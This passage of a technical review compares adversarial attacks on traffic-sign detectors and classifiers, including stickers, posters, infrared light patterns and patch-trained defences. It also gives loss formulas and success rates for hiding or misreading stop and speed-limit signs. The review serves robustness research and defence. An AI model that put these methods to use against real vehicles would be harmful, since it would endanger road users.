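Their own single-image result counts against that explanation, because a tiny change defeated Faster R-CNN even though it had to predict boxes there too. Large changes were needed when one pattern had to work from many viewpoints, which also makes classifiers harder to attack. Box prediction may add to the difficulty, because the boxes shift from view to view, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

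### Attacking every region at once

Faster R-CNN usually covers one sign with several proposed regions of different sizes and shapes, and the attack fails if any of them still yields "stop sign". Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, dealt with this by attacking all the regions together. At each step, the computer places the altered sign on a random background, at a random size and angle, and runs the detector's first half to obtain the proposed regions. The detector deletes overlapping regions before labelling the rest. Deletion is all-or-nothing and gives the attacker no usable gradient, so Chen and colleagues treat the surviving regions as fixed for that step. They then change the pattern to reduce:

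average over views of [ (1/m) Σᵢ L(label of region i, target class) ] + c × ‖pattern − original sign‖²

Here m is the number of regions, L is the classification loss, and c sets how closely the result must resemble a real sign. The next step uses a new view and new regions. Only the red part of the sign could change, so the white lettering stayed readable.

The detector labelled the sign designed to look like a person as "person" in 13 of 15 indoor photographs taken from different positions, and as a stop sign in one. Chen and colleagues then drove towards each printed sign at 5 to 15 mph, with an ordinary stop sign beside it. The detector found the ordinary sign in every frame.

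| Attacker's chosen class | Frames | Wrong label | Nothing detected | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 | 214 | 1 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 | 284 | 0 |
| None (any error) | 367 | 6 | 361 | 0 |

The loss covered only labels, but the most common result was no detection at all. Faster R-CNN treats "background" as one of its possible labels, and Chen and colleagues ignored detections with confidence below 30%. A pattern that suppresses "stop sign" without making another class convincing therefore hides the sign, so an attack on a joint detector can fail to produce the wrong label and still hide the object.

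The patterns did not transfer reliably to other detectors. Six of the seven tested still found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of the pattern with no chosen class. The "person" pattern transferred better, and three of the seven found a stop sign in four photographs or fewer.

### Making stop signs disappear from YOLO

Eykholt and colleagues adapted their RP2 method to attack the detector YOLO v2 in the same year. Their first patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image, probably because a detector also uses the surroundings. They therefore placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. They also penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, because pixelated patterns lost their effect at a distance.

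They filmed the signs as the camera approached from 30 feet away and passed them. A printed poster covering the whole sign kept YOLO v2 from reporting a stop sign in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Two rectangular stickers did the same in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. The sticker results weakened what remained of Lu and colleagues' position, since they had found that patterns on a small part of the sign mostly failed.

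The patterns also fooled Faster R-CNN in the same videos, although they weren't designed for it. The poster worked in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors, and the stickers in 58.9% and 18.9%. A high confidence threshold raised these success rates. This version of Faster R-CNN reported only detections with at least 80% confidence, so a stop sign that scored 0.7 counted as hidden. Under the 30% threshold that Chen and colleagues used, the same frame would have counted as a failed attack.

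Eykholt and colleagues also did not report how often the detectors missed an unaltered sign in the same conditions. They counted every frame without a stop-sign detection as a successful attack, whether the detector detected nothing or something else. Their poster shows a case in which YOLO labels the sign an umbrella.

Appearing attacks, which make a detector report an object that isn't there, also had some success. Stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO v2 report stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers considered these results preliminary.

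### Road tests on a detector trained for signs

The detectors in the stop-sign experiments could recognize no other road sign. Jia and colleagues instead attacked a YOLOv5 detector that they had trained on 50 classes of Chinese road sign. To imitate a camera in a moving car, they added blur and changes of resolution to the usual random rotations and lighting changes, and placed the sign at varying positions and sizes in traffic scenes.

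They built a different pattern for each goal. The hiding attack lowers the objectness of the boxes around the sign, while the misreading attacks keep objectness high and change the class probabilities. Because this detector had learned only road signs, its objectness score estimates whether a sign is present, which is also the first stage's task in a two-stage pipeline. This experiment is therefore more informative about such a pipeline than the earlier ones.

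The targets were a 40 km/h sign and, for the appearing attack, a blank surface that the detector was supposed to report as a 5 km/h limit. Jia and colleagues filmed more than 100,000 frames from up to 30 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, in sun, under cloud and at night. They also filmed from a car travelling at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day, and tested the patterns on four other detectors trained on the same signs, using views from straight ahead.

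| Attack | YOLOv5, from the moving car | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 96.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Appearing | 60.5% | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |
| Untargeted misreading | 90.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Targeted misreading (40 to 60) | 92.9% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |

In the moving car, hiding had the highest success rate, even though success was defined more strictly for it. Jia and colleagues divided hiding successes by all frames, but they counted misreading only in frames where the detector had correctly identified the unaltered sign. Hiding also transferred best overall. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a hiding attack only has to remove the features that mark something as a sign, while a targeted attack also has to imitate another sign, and imitation depends more on the particular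 model.

The attacks' success rates varied greatly with conditions. On a cloudy day at 25 to 30 metres, the success rate for hiding signs dropped to 50% from straight ahead, and the rate for untargeted misreading dropped below 20% at some angles. Targeted misreading nearly always failed within 10 metres at night. A 2021 production car also failed to read two of the signs.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that detectors find signs reliably and only the labels are fragile, but they don't establish that hiding a sign is easier than changing its label. Jia and colleagues set the strength of each pattern separately and did not compare how visible the changes were, so the hiding pattern may have altered the sign more. The attacks on YOLOv5 also relied on full access to the model.

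### Detection transformers

Many of the most accurate detectors are now detection transformers, which descend from a 2020 design called DETR. They don't use region proposals, and the original design doesn't use non-maximum suppression either. An encoder combines information from across the image, using attention weights that set how much each location draws on the others. A decoder then outputs a fixed number of predictions, each with a box and a class, which can be "no object".

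The threshold argument applies here too. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) applied standard classifier attacks to DETR's class predictions and did not target its boxes. One of these attacks, PGD, still cut average precision from 42.0 to 7.0 on COCO and from 37.8 to 3.4 on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes.

*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack whose objective does not use the detector's output. The attack changes the image so that the attention weights inside detected objects become useless. One version makes each location in an object draw equally on every part of the image, so all these locations receive the same averaged context instead of information suited to their position. Another reverses the weights, so each location draws most on what it would normally ignore.

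The attack changed each pixel by at most 8/255 and reduced DETR's mAP on COCO from 42.1 to 0.97. It reduced the mAP of DINO, a more accurate successor, from 56.8 to 1.44. Random noise of the same strength lowered DETR's mAP by only about two points. The strongest earlier attack, published in 2025, had left the two models at 4.1 and 7.3. The largest model in the study, with over a billion parameters, fell from 62.1 to 11.6. Images altered to fool DETR also reduced the mAP of a smaller version of DINO from 49.2 to 12.2.

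Greater accuracy has therefore not made detectors robust to faint digital changes. But Jayasundara and colleagues altered whole stored images, whereas an attacker on a road controls only the sign or its surroundings. The encoder also supplies information for both boxes and labels, so either could have failed first.

### Do the boxes move?

Most of these attacks lower a score or change a label, and success at either does not show that boxes are easy to displace.

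Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, did aim at the boxes. Their attack, R-AP, targets the region proposal network, the part of Faster R-CNN that proposes regions. It minimises the sum of two losses:

label loss = Σⱼ zⱼ log sⱼ

shape loss = Σⱼ zⱼ [ (Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)² ]

Here sⱼ is the objectness of proposal j, and zⱼ is 1 if the proposal overlaps a real object and has a high enough score, and 0 otherwise. The network normally corrects each proposal's position, width and height by Δx, Δy, Δw and Δh. The label loss pushes objectness down, while the shape loss pushes the corrections towards a very large value τ, which would move the box far off the object.

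R-AP reduced the mAP of one version of Faster R-CNN from 59.2 to 5.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The mAP of four other versions fell from 47–65 to 11–17. Against R-FCN, a detector whose internals the attack did not use, a combination of five perturbations lowered mAP only from 60.1 to 47.0.

Li and colleagues did not test the two losses separately, so lower objectness could account for most of the damage. But the boxes may also have moved. On clean images, the first version's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 was 80% of its mAP at 0.5. Under the combined perturbation, which left more detections to examine, the ratio was 68%. The surviving boxes seem to have fitted their objects less well, although a change in how the detector ranked its detections could also shift these scores.

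Nazeri and colleagues tried something similar on DETR, extending a classifier attack with terms that push boxes away from their objects. On COCO, the new attack did more damage than the strongest setting of the original on all four versions of DETR, but on KITTI it did less on all four. The new attack also differed from the original in other ways, so the box terms may not explain either result. A direct test would measure how far the boxes move while the detector still detects the object.

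That test does not matter to an attacker who wants a car to miss a sign, because lowering the score is enough. But some results from joint detectors do not carry over to a two-stage pipeline. If an attack makes a joint detector read a 40 sign as a 60, a detector trained only to find signs might still find it, and the error would then occur in the classifier. If the attack makes the joint detector mistake a stop sign for a person or background, a sign detector might well miss it too.

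## Inside one detector, do labels fail before boxes?

Researchers can aim an attack on a joint detector at its labels or at its boxes and compare the damage. The results depend on the data and on whether the detector has been hardened. They also depend on what counts as a label, because many detectors treat "no object" as a class.

### A loss for labels and a loss for boxes

During training, a joint detector reduces a loss with two parts:

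total loss = classification loss + localisation loss

The classification loss is high when the detector gives the correct class a low probability. The localisation loss is high when a predicted box differs from the true one in position or size. An attacker can choose either part and look for the perturbation δ, within the budget ε, that makes it as large as possible:

label attack: maximise over δ the classification loss of x + δ

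box attack: maximise over δ the localisation loss of x + δ

*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) used this division to sort earlier attacks. The stop-sign attacks on YOLO and Faster R-CNN used only the classification loss, while R-AP, which attacks region proposals, used both the classification and localization losses.

Zhang and Wang then measured how each attack affects each task. Their detector was SSD, which adjusts and labels a fixed set of default boxes in a single pass. They took the default boxes that overlapped a real object with an IoU above 0.5, before non-maximum suppression removed any. For these boxes, they computed the share with the correct label, ignoring position, and the mean IoU between the adjusted boxes and the true ones, ignoring labels. This comes close to the direct test that the R-AP experiments lacked, because a box with the wrong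 label still counts toward the mean IoU.

A single-step attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered both measures, whichever loss it targeted. Zhang and Wang give two reasons why an attack on one task harms the other. Both tasks use features from the same base network, and non-maximum suppression uses class scores and box positions together. They took these measurements before suppression, so the shared features must account for the damage here. However, the two attacks are not interchangeable, because for many pixels the change that most increases one loss differs from the one that most increases the other.

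The experiment does not rank the two tasks, because label accuracy and mean IoU are different quantities. A 20-point fall in accuracy is not obviously better or worse than a 0.2 fall in IoU. The mAP after each attack measures both attacks on one scale, but it doesn't separate label errors from box errors. Either attack was enough to disable SSD on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs of 20 classes of everyday objects, where its mAP fell from 72.1 to 1.5 under the label attack and to 0.0 under the box attack.

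### Training on both attacks

Adversarial training for a classifier needs only one kind of attacked image, but a detector has both a classification loss and a localisation loss, so engineers have to decide whether the attack should increase one of them or their total. Zhang and Wang argue that when an attack targets the total, the gradients of the two losses interfere with each other. Their method instead makes two attacked copies of each training image, one with a gradient step that raises the classification loss and one with a step that raises the localisation loss. It then trains the detector on the copy with the higher total loss.

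| SSD trained on | mAP, clean images | mAP, label attack | mAP, box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Label attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Box attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Attacks on the total loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| The more harmful of the label and box attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

All four hardened detectors did better against the box attack than against the label attack, while the undefended detector did slightly worse against the box attack. Training on label attacks also protected against box attacks better than training on box attacks did, which suggests that robust labels and robust boxes need many of the same features.

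Zhang and Wang's full method lowered the detector's mAP on clean images by 24 points, a third of its original score, and the detector still missed many objects under attack.

### Are boxes sturdier after training?

In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) make the clearest claim that labels are the weaker part. They conclude that localisation is much more robust than classification in adversarially trained detectors. In their example images, these detectors' boxes stay fairly close to the objects while the labels go wrong. The label attack also raised the classification loss by much more than the box attack raised the localisation loss.

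The comparison of losses is weak evidence because the two losses have different scales. Suppose one attack lowers the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.4, so that a rival at 0.5 wins. The classification loss is −log p, and it rises by about 0.8. Suppose another attack shifts a perfectly placed box sideways by a third of its width, which brings the IoU down to 0.5. SSD's localisation loss for an error d is:

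d² ÷ 2 if d is less than 1, and d − ½ otherwise

If the software measures the shift in box widths, d is 0.33 and the loss is about 0.06. If it measures in tenths of a box width, d is 3.3 and the loss is about 2.8. The box error looks much smaller or much larger than the label error, depending on the unit. These figures are invented, but the problem also arises in training. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, point out that both losses are unbounded and one can grow until it dominates the total. They cap each loss separately to bring the two onto a similar scale.

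The difference in mAP was much smaller in Dong and colleagues' own experiments. Their undefended SSD fell from 77.5 to 1.8 under the label attack and to 4.5 under the box attack, so it failed at both tasks. Their hardened detector, RobustDet, includes a small network that estimates whether an image has been attacked and adjusts the detector's filters accordingly, so clean and attacked images can use partly different parameters. On PASCAL VOC, the best version of RobustDet scored 74.8 on clean images, 45.9 under the label attack and 49.1 under the box attack. On COCO, the box attack was more damaging, and the best version scored 19.4 under it and 20.6 under the label attack.

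RobustDet lost less than 3 points on clean PASCAL VOC images, far less than Zhang and Wang's detector did. Dong and colleagues attribute the usual loss to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. In a conventionally hardened detector, learning from either kind made objects in most images of the other kind harder to detect.

### New measurements from 2026

A more recent comparison of label and box attacks comes from Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*. They harden a detector without showing it any attacked images, by limiting how fast its outputs can change. A network g has Lipschitz constant L if, for every image x and perturbation δ:

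‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L × ‖δ‖₂

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With a smaller L, an attacker needs a larger perturbation to use up a given margin. For a chain of layers, L is at most the product of the layers' constants. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, its constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any input. Lébé and colleagues build layers whose singular values stay close to 1, so that perturbations don't grow and the training signal doesn't fade.

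They applied this to SSD and to FCOS, which predicts boxes from points in the image instead of from default boxes. The perturbation budget was 3 for PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, and 1 for the other datasets. Spreading a budget of 3 evenly over a 300×300-pixel PASCAL VOC image changes each colour value by only about 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Detector | Data | mAP, clean | mAP, label attack | mAP, box attack |
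|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Everyday objects | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| LipSSD | Everyday objects | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| SSD | Driving scenes (KITTI) | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| LipSSD | Driving scenes (KITTI) | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| SSD | Airport runways (LARD) | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| LipSSD | Airport runways (LARD) | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| FCOS | Airport runways (LARD) | 96.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| LipFCOS | Airport runways (LARD) | 88.8 | 67.1 | 37.4 |

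The label attack did more damage than the box attack on everyday objects and driving scenes, most clearly to the hardened detector on everyday objects. On runways, the box attack did more damage to all four detectors, and much more to both versions of FCOS.

The runway result is the most relevant to two-stage pipelines. The runway detectors look for only one kind of object, so their classification loss covers just the choice between runway and background, as it would in a detector trained only to find signs. Runways in these images are also usually very small, like distant signs, and a shift of a few pixels can push a small box below the IoU threshold. The experiment doesn't show whether the single class or the small size made the boxes so vulnerable. Lébé and colleagues also left the final box-predicting layers unconstrained, which may have made the hardened detectors' boxes more vulnerable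 but can't explain the results for the undefended detectors.

On everyday objects, Lébé and colleagues also ran one attack meant to change objects' labels and another meant to make objects vanish. The distinction matters because SSD treats background as a class, so its classification loss rises both when it labels a dog as a cat and when it labels the dog as background. In a two-stage pipeline, the second error would be the detector's. LipSSD scored an mAP of 52.0 under the label attack and 37.4 under the vanishing attack. An adversarially trained SSD without the Lipschitz limits, tested with a larger budget of 5, scored 38.4 and 33.1. The undefended SSD scored 1.2 and 2.2.

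Attacks made the hardened detectors miss objects more easily than mislabel them. Part of the difference may come from the attacks themselves, since hiding an object is easier than giving it a chosen wrong label. Still, the large drop under SSD's general "label attack" isn't evidence that a separate classifier would fail first.

The same experiments suggest that much of the drop in clean score from adversarial training came from details of the set-up. Lébé and colleagues retrained SSD with Zhang and Wang's method and got a clean score of 46.6, close to the original 48.0. A version without batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the signals inside a network, reached 64.1 and was more robust to every attack they tried. Combining the method with a less strict version of LipSSD gave slightly worse results against the two attacks used in training, but better results against the four others.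 Against renaming, for example, the combination scored 53.7, compared with 38.4 without LipSSD. A Lipschitz-limited detector takes about twice as long to train but runs at normal speed.

### Attacking objectness on its own

YOLOv4, like YOLOv3, has separate losses for objectness, boxes and classes, which makes it easier to separate naming an object from finding it. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Choi and Tian, 2022) targeted each loss individually and then all three together, using ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 on KITTI and on the COCO images that contain traffic.

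| Target of the attack | mAP, KITTI | mAP, COCO traffic images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.1 | 66.1 |
| Class labels | 70.5 | 62.5 |
| Boxes | 69.4 | 62.9 |
| Objectness | 24.3 | 19.0 |
| All three | 24.6 | 19.2 |

Attacks on labels and boxes did about equally little damage, while the attack on objectness removed more than two thirds of the mAP. Adding the label and box losses to the objectness attack did not make it stronger. Even with a perturbation budget of 2/255, the objectness attack lowered mAP on KITTI by 42.6 points, while the label and box attacks each lowered it by about one point.

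SSD's classification loss includes the decision about whether a box contains an object, which helps to explain why label attacks were so destructive against it. YOLOv4's class loss covers only boxes that contain an object and leaves that decision to the objectness score. This difference doesn't explain why the box attack was also so much weaker against YOLOv4, but the studies also used different data and numbers of attack steps.

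Choi and Tian suggest that objectness is so important because both boxes and labels depend on it. The objectness attack hid objects, but it also caused many false detections in their example images, because the objectness loss rises when the detector gives a high score to empty background. The mAP doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

The label attack was weak in this experiment, but an attack of this kind would probably do more damage to a detector with hundreds of sign classes. KITTI had three classes here (car, cyclist and pedestrian) and the COCO subset had eight, including the stop sign. No two of them look as alike as two speed limit signs.

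Defences that ignored objectness left much of this weakness. Choi and Tian trained several versions of YOLOv4 and tested them on KITTI with the objectness attack at a budget of 4/255. The undefended detector scored 28.4, the one trained with Zhang and Wang's method scored 36.1, and the one trained on objectness attacks scored 49.4. The gap was smaller on the COCO traffic images, where the best version, trained on whichever of the three attacks did the most harm, scored 34.8 and Zhang and Wang's method scored 33.3.

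### How large a patch does each error need?

Patch attacks allow another comparison, because patch area is measured in the same unit whatever the attacker's goal. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, searched for the smallest patches that would fool four detectors. They built each patch from up to ten rectangles and optimised the rectangles' positions, sizes and colours, with a penalty on total area.

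One attack lowered the score of the correct class until no box with that class overlapped the object. The detector could then report a different class or nothing. The other attack pushed the predicted box sideways and succeeded when no box of the correct class reached an IoU of 0.5 with the true box. The table gives the average patch area as a share of the object's area, for people in COCO images and cars in dashboard videos.

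| Detector | Person: remove correct detection | Person: shift box | Car: remove correct detection | Car: shift box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 9.4% | 13.9% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 9.7% | 14.1% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| SSD | 6.4% | 8.8% | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 5.6% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 11.7% |

In all eight comparisons, shifting the box took a larger patch. For cars and YOLOv3 it took about four times the area.

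Under Zhu and colleagues' definitions of success, a patch that achieves the first goal also achieves the second, because if no correct box overlaps the object, no correct box has an IoU of 0.5 with it either. The second goal therefore can't require a larger patch. The search found larger ones because it was set up to move the boxes, which was a less efficient way to spoil the detection than lowering their scores, so an attacker free to choose would lower the scores.

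This supports the view that box positions are robust, but it doesn't show that naming an object is easier to disrupt than finding it. The results of the score-lowering attack combine wrong labels with missed objects, and Zhu and colleagues describe it as mainly a disappearing attack. They also tested only sideways shifts, on digital images, with patches made separately for each image. The IoU threshold also helped the boxes, because it counts a box as correct even when its position is slightly off.

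### Errors between neighbouring video frames

If labels were the main source of instability, a detector scored only on its boxes should be much steadier. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) tested this without an attacker in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* They took one frame from each of 1,109 videos and compared it with up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Human reviewers removed neighbouring frames that looked noticeably different. The team then scored each detector on the original frames and again on whichever neighbour of each frame gave the worst result.

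| Detector | mAP, labels counted | mAP, labels ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, 50-layer network | 62.8 → 48.8 (drop of 14.0) | 76.6 → 64.2 (drop of 12.4) |
| Faster R-CNN, 101-layer network | 63.1 → 50.6 (drop of 12.5) | 77.8 → 66.3 (drop of 11.5) |
| R-FCN, 101-layer network | 79.4 → 63.7 (drop of 15.7) | 80.9 → 70.3 (drop of 10.6) |

Ignoring labels raised the smaller Faster R-CNN's score by almost 14 points on the original frames, so wrong labels were a common error there. But it reduced the drop in score between frames by only 1.6 and 1.0 points for the two versions of Faster R-CNN. For R-FCN, another proposal-based detector, the drop shrank by about 5 points, a third of the total. Shankar and colleagues conclude that small natural changes cause both classification and localisation errors.

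The boxes look a little more robust than the labels when the loss is measured as a share of the starting score. The smaller Faster R-CNN lost 22% of its mAP with labels counted and 16% with labels ignored. The 16% also includes objects that the detector missed completely, so it doesn't show how far the remaining boxes moved.

These detectors are old, and natural changes do not target specific weaknesses. An attacker might find one in the labels that ordinary camera movement never exposes. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that a detector's boxes stay reliable while only its labels are unstable. In a two-stage pipeline, some of the detector's instability would reach the classifier as missing or badly placed crops.

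### Hardening detectors against patches and clothing

Most of these defences target faint changes across the whole image, not strong patterns on a single object. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends adversarial training to cover such patterns. During training, each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch at a random position inside its box. If the patch always sat in the same place, the detector could learn to locate the box from the patch. The method divides the patch into 64 squares and uses the gradient to keep the half where changes do the most harm. It also adds faint noise of up to 4/255 across the whole image.

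Li and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN against three attacks that hide people: a printed patch, clothing with a repeating pattern, and clothing that resembles ordinary camouflage. They applied the patch to photographs and put the clothing on computer-generated people. The scores are average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the clean scores come from the photographs.

| Training method | Clean | Patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage |
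|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 92.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Strongest earlier adversarial training | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT nearly doubled the best earlier score against the repeating pattern and lowered the score on clean photographs by less than one point. A detector trained only with patches scored below 2 against both kinds of clothing. Adding the faint noise raised those scores to about 25 and 20, before Li and colleagues introduced the gradient-based choice of squares. Gains on other detector designs were uneven. A detection transformer trained with PBCAT scored 56.8 against camouflage but only 16.8 against the repeating pattern.

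In videos, the hardened Faster R-CNN found people wearing the real clothing in most frames, while the ordinary one often missed them. All three attacks try to hide a person, so PBCAT's results are much more about finding objects than labeling them.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defends a YOLO detector without training on attacks. It uses random numbers to generate ten variants of the detector, and it can generate new ones for every frame. Each variant has slightly different parameters and receives a copy of the image with the pixels shuffled inside small blocks, in an order set by the same random numbers. An attacker who knows the whole design still can't know which variants will process the next frame, so a patch that fools one variant may fail against another.

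In a test on stop signs, the patches succeeded in 72.8% of frames against the ordinary detector and 19.5% against the ten variants. Using different parameters alone lowered the rate to 61.3%, and shuffling alone lowered it to 49.8%. The system accepted any object that at least one variant found, which increased false detections and reduced mAP on clean COCO images from 56.2 to 42.4. A more selective way of combining the results raised mAP to 54.1 and kept the gain in robustness.

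The selective method keeps a low-confidence detection if its objectness scores vary widely across the variants. This happens when a patch hides a sign from some variants but not others, while ordinary false detections tend to produce more consistent scores.

Running all ten variants takes about 13 times as much computation as one detector and allows only 5.4 frames a second on a small vehicle computer. A second mode runs one detector and adds the variants only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. It averaged 13.9 frames a second under attack and 68.7 otherwise, and patches succeeded in 5.8% of frames in an outdoor test. This mode can't help with a sign that the detector never found, or with one that it keeps detecting but mislabels. Wu and colleagues count missed, mislabelled and badly placed objects together as successful attacks, so their success rates don't show which errors the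 defence prevents.

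## Physical attacks on sign classifiers and sign detectors compared

A joint detector has no separate classifier, so attacking it cannot show whether a two-stage pipeline would fail first at detecting a sign or at classifying it. Zimmer and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by using the same kind of physical alteration, a pattern of near-infrared light, against both separate sign classifiers and joint detectors. In their simulations, hiding a sign from a detector was easier than making a classifier misclassify it, but in their tests from a moving car, both attacks succeeded about equally often. Most other physical attacks target only one kind of model.

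### A pattern that people cannot see

Near-infrared light lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. According to Zimmer and colleagues, many car cameras don't filter it out, because a filter adds cost and makes the camera perform worse in the dark.

To simulate its effect on a camera's image, Zimmer and colleagues add light to each colour channel of the image in proportion to how much red is already there:

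new value = old value + ρ × old value of the red channel

The factor ρ is largest for the red channel. It shrinks as daylight increases, because the infrared source has fixed power and so contributes a smaller share of the total light. The team estimated ρ from photographs of signs with and without infrared light. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time on real infrared photographs and 88% to 94% of the time on simulated ones, so the simulation probably understates the effect slightly.

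The pattern consists of small squares that stay unlit while the rest of the sign receives infrared light. The attacker can see the model's scores but not its parameters, and looks for an arrangement of squares that pushes the margin below zero or, for hiding, the detector's highest score below its threshold. For a targeted misreading, the quantity to push below zero is:

highest score of any other class − score of the chosen class

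The computer starts with a random arrangement, moves some of the squares to new random positions and runs the model again. It keeps the new arrangement only if the quantity has fallen. At first it moves half the squares at a time, and by the end only one. Each run counts as a query, and the number of queries roughly measures how hard the model was to fool.

### Simulated attacks in dim and bright light

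The classifiers were the small networks that researchers commonly use with GTSRB and LISA. The detectors were a YOLOv8 model trained on European speed limits and stop signs from Mapillary, and a Faster R-CNN trained on GTSDB.

| Attack | Model | Success at 10 lux | Average queries | Success at 5,000 lux | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading, any wrong class | GTSRB classifier | 95.07% | 68 | 28.56% | 747 |
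| Misreading, any wrong class | LISA classifier | 97.95% | 72 | 40.75% | 726 |
| Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | GTSRB classifier | 76.42% | 376 | 1.25% | 995 |
| Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | LISA classifier | 98.49% | 91 | 25.76% | 877 |
| Hiding | YOLOv8 | 100% | 3 | 84.52% | 301 |
| Hiding | Faster R-CNN | 100% | 5 | 56.25% | 596 |

In very dim light (10 lux), nearly every attack worked, so the success rates barely show which model was weaker. The query counts differ much more. YOLOv8 stopped detecting a sign after about three queries, while the GTSRB classifier took about 68 to give any wrong label. At 5,000 lux, where the attacker has less usable light, both detectors still failed more often than either classifier.

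Targeted misreading suffered most from the bright light, and on the German signs it almost never worked.

Even 5,000 lux is dimmer than ordinary daylight. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports about 7,000 lux under cloud and 18,000 in sunshine during outdoor tests of a different attack. Zimmer and colleagues ran their physical tests at about 1,000 lux, so their high success rates apply more to shade, dusk and night than to midday.

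### How much does a random pattern achieve?

Zimmer and colleagues also placed the squares at random, without a search. Averaged over several pattern sizes, a single random pattern made the GTSRB classifier give a wrong label 45.4% of the time and hid the sign from YOLOv8 67.4% of the time. With the largest number of squares, a random pattern hid 84.9% of signs. The search raised the averages to 90.6% for wrong labels and 98.3% for hidden signs.

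A random patchwork of oddly coloured squares was usually enough to hide a sign from YOLOv8, so much of the attack's success did not depend on finding a special weakness in the detector. This is still a problem for anyone relying on the detector, but it is closer to a failure under unusual lighting than to a finely tuned adversarial attack. The classifier was more robust to random patterns, and the search accounted for about half of the attack's success against it.

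When Zimmer and colleagues built a pattern on one classifier and tried it on another, it caused an error in 56% to 77% of cases. Patterns that hid signs from one detector hid them from the other in about 93% of cases. Hiding appears to transfer much better, but if most random patterns already hide the sign, a pattern can work on both detectors without exploiting a shared weakness.

### From a moving car

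For the physical tests, the team made ten patterns for each kind of attack. They first filmed from fixed positions and then drove towards the sign from 30 metres away.

| Attack | Fixed camera, outdoors | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
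| Any wrong class | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign hidden from a joint detector | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

Hiding no longer had the large advantage it had in the simulations. It did slightly worse than untargeted misreading at 10 km/h and slightly better at 30 km/h.

The five-point gap between misreading and hiding probably means little. At 10 km/h, all three targeted attacks did 9 to 15 points better than the untargeted attack, which accepted any wrong class. That would be impossible with the same sign and pattern, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The difference must come from the signs, the patterns or the drives, and any of these could also explain the five-point gap. Zimmer and colleagues attribute some of the fluctuation to small variations in the car's path and to the tests having lasted several hours.

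The fixed indoor tests allow a closer comparison. At the nine camera positions where the team tested both goals, untargeted misreading succeeded in 88 of 90 attempts and hiding in 85 of 90. Here too, both attacks succeeded so often that the comparison could hardly show a difference between them.

### Why these results do not rank the two stages

Hiding a sign from a detector and making a classifier misread it are different tasks, and only hiding depends on a confidence threshold that the developer chooses. Lowering that threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would make it harder to hide signs from the same detector, but would also produce more false detections. The query counts, three for one task and 68 for the other, therefore measure different kinds of difficulty.

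The data also differed. The GTSRB classifier sorted 32×32-pixel crops into 43 classes, while YOLOv8 received street scenes and chose among nine classes. The two classifiers' different results for stop signs show that a change of dataset alone can have a large effect.

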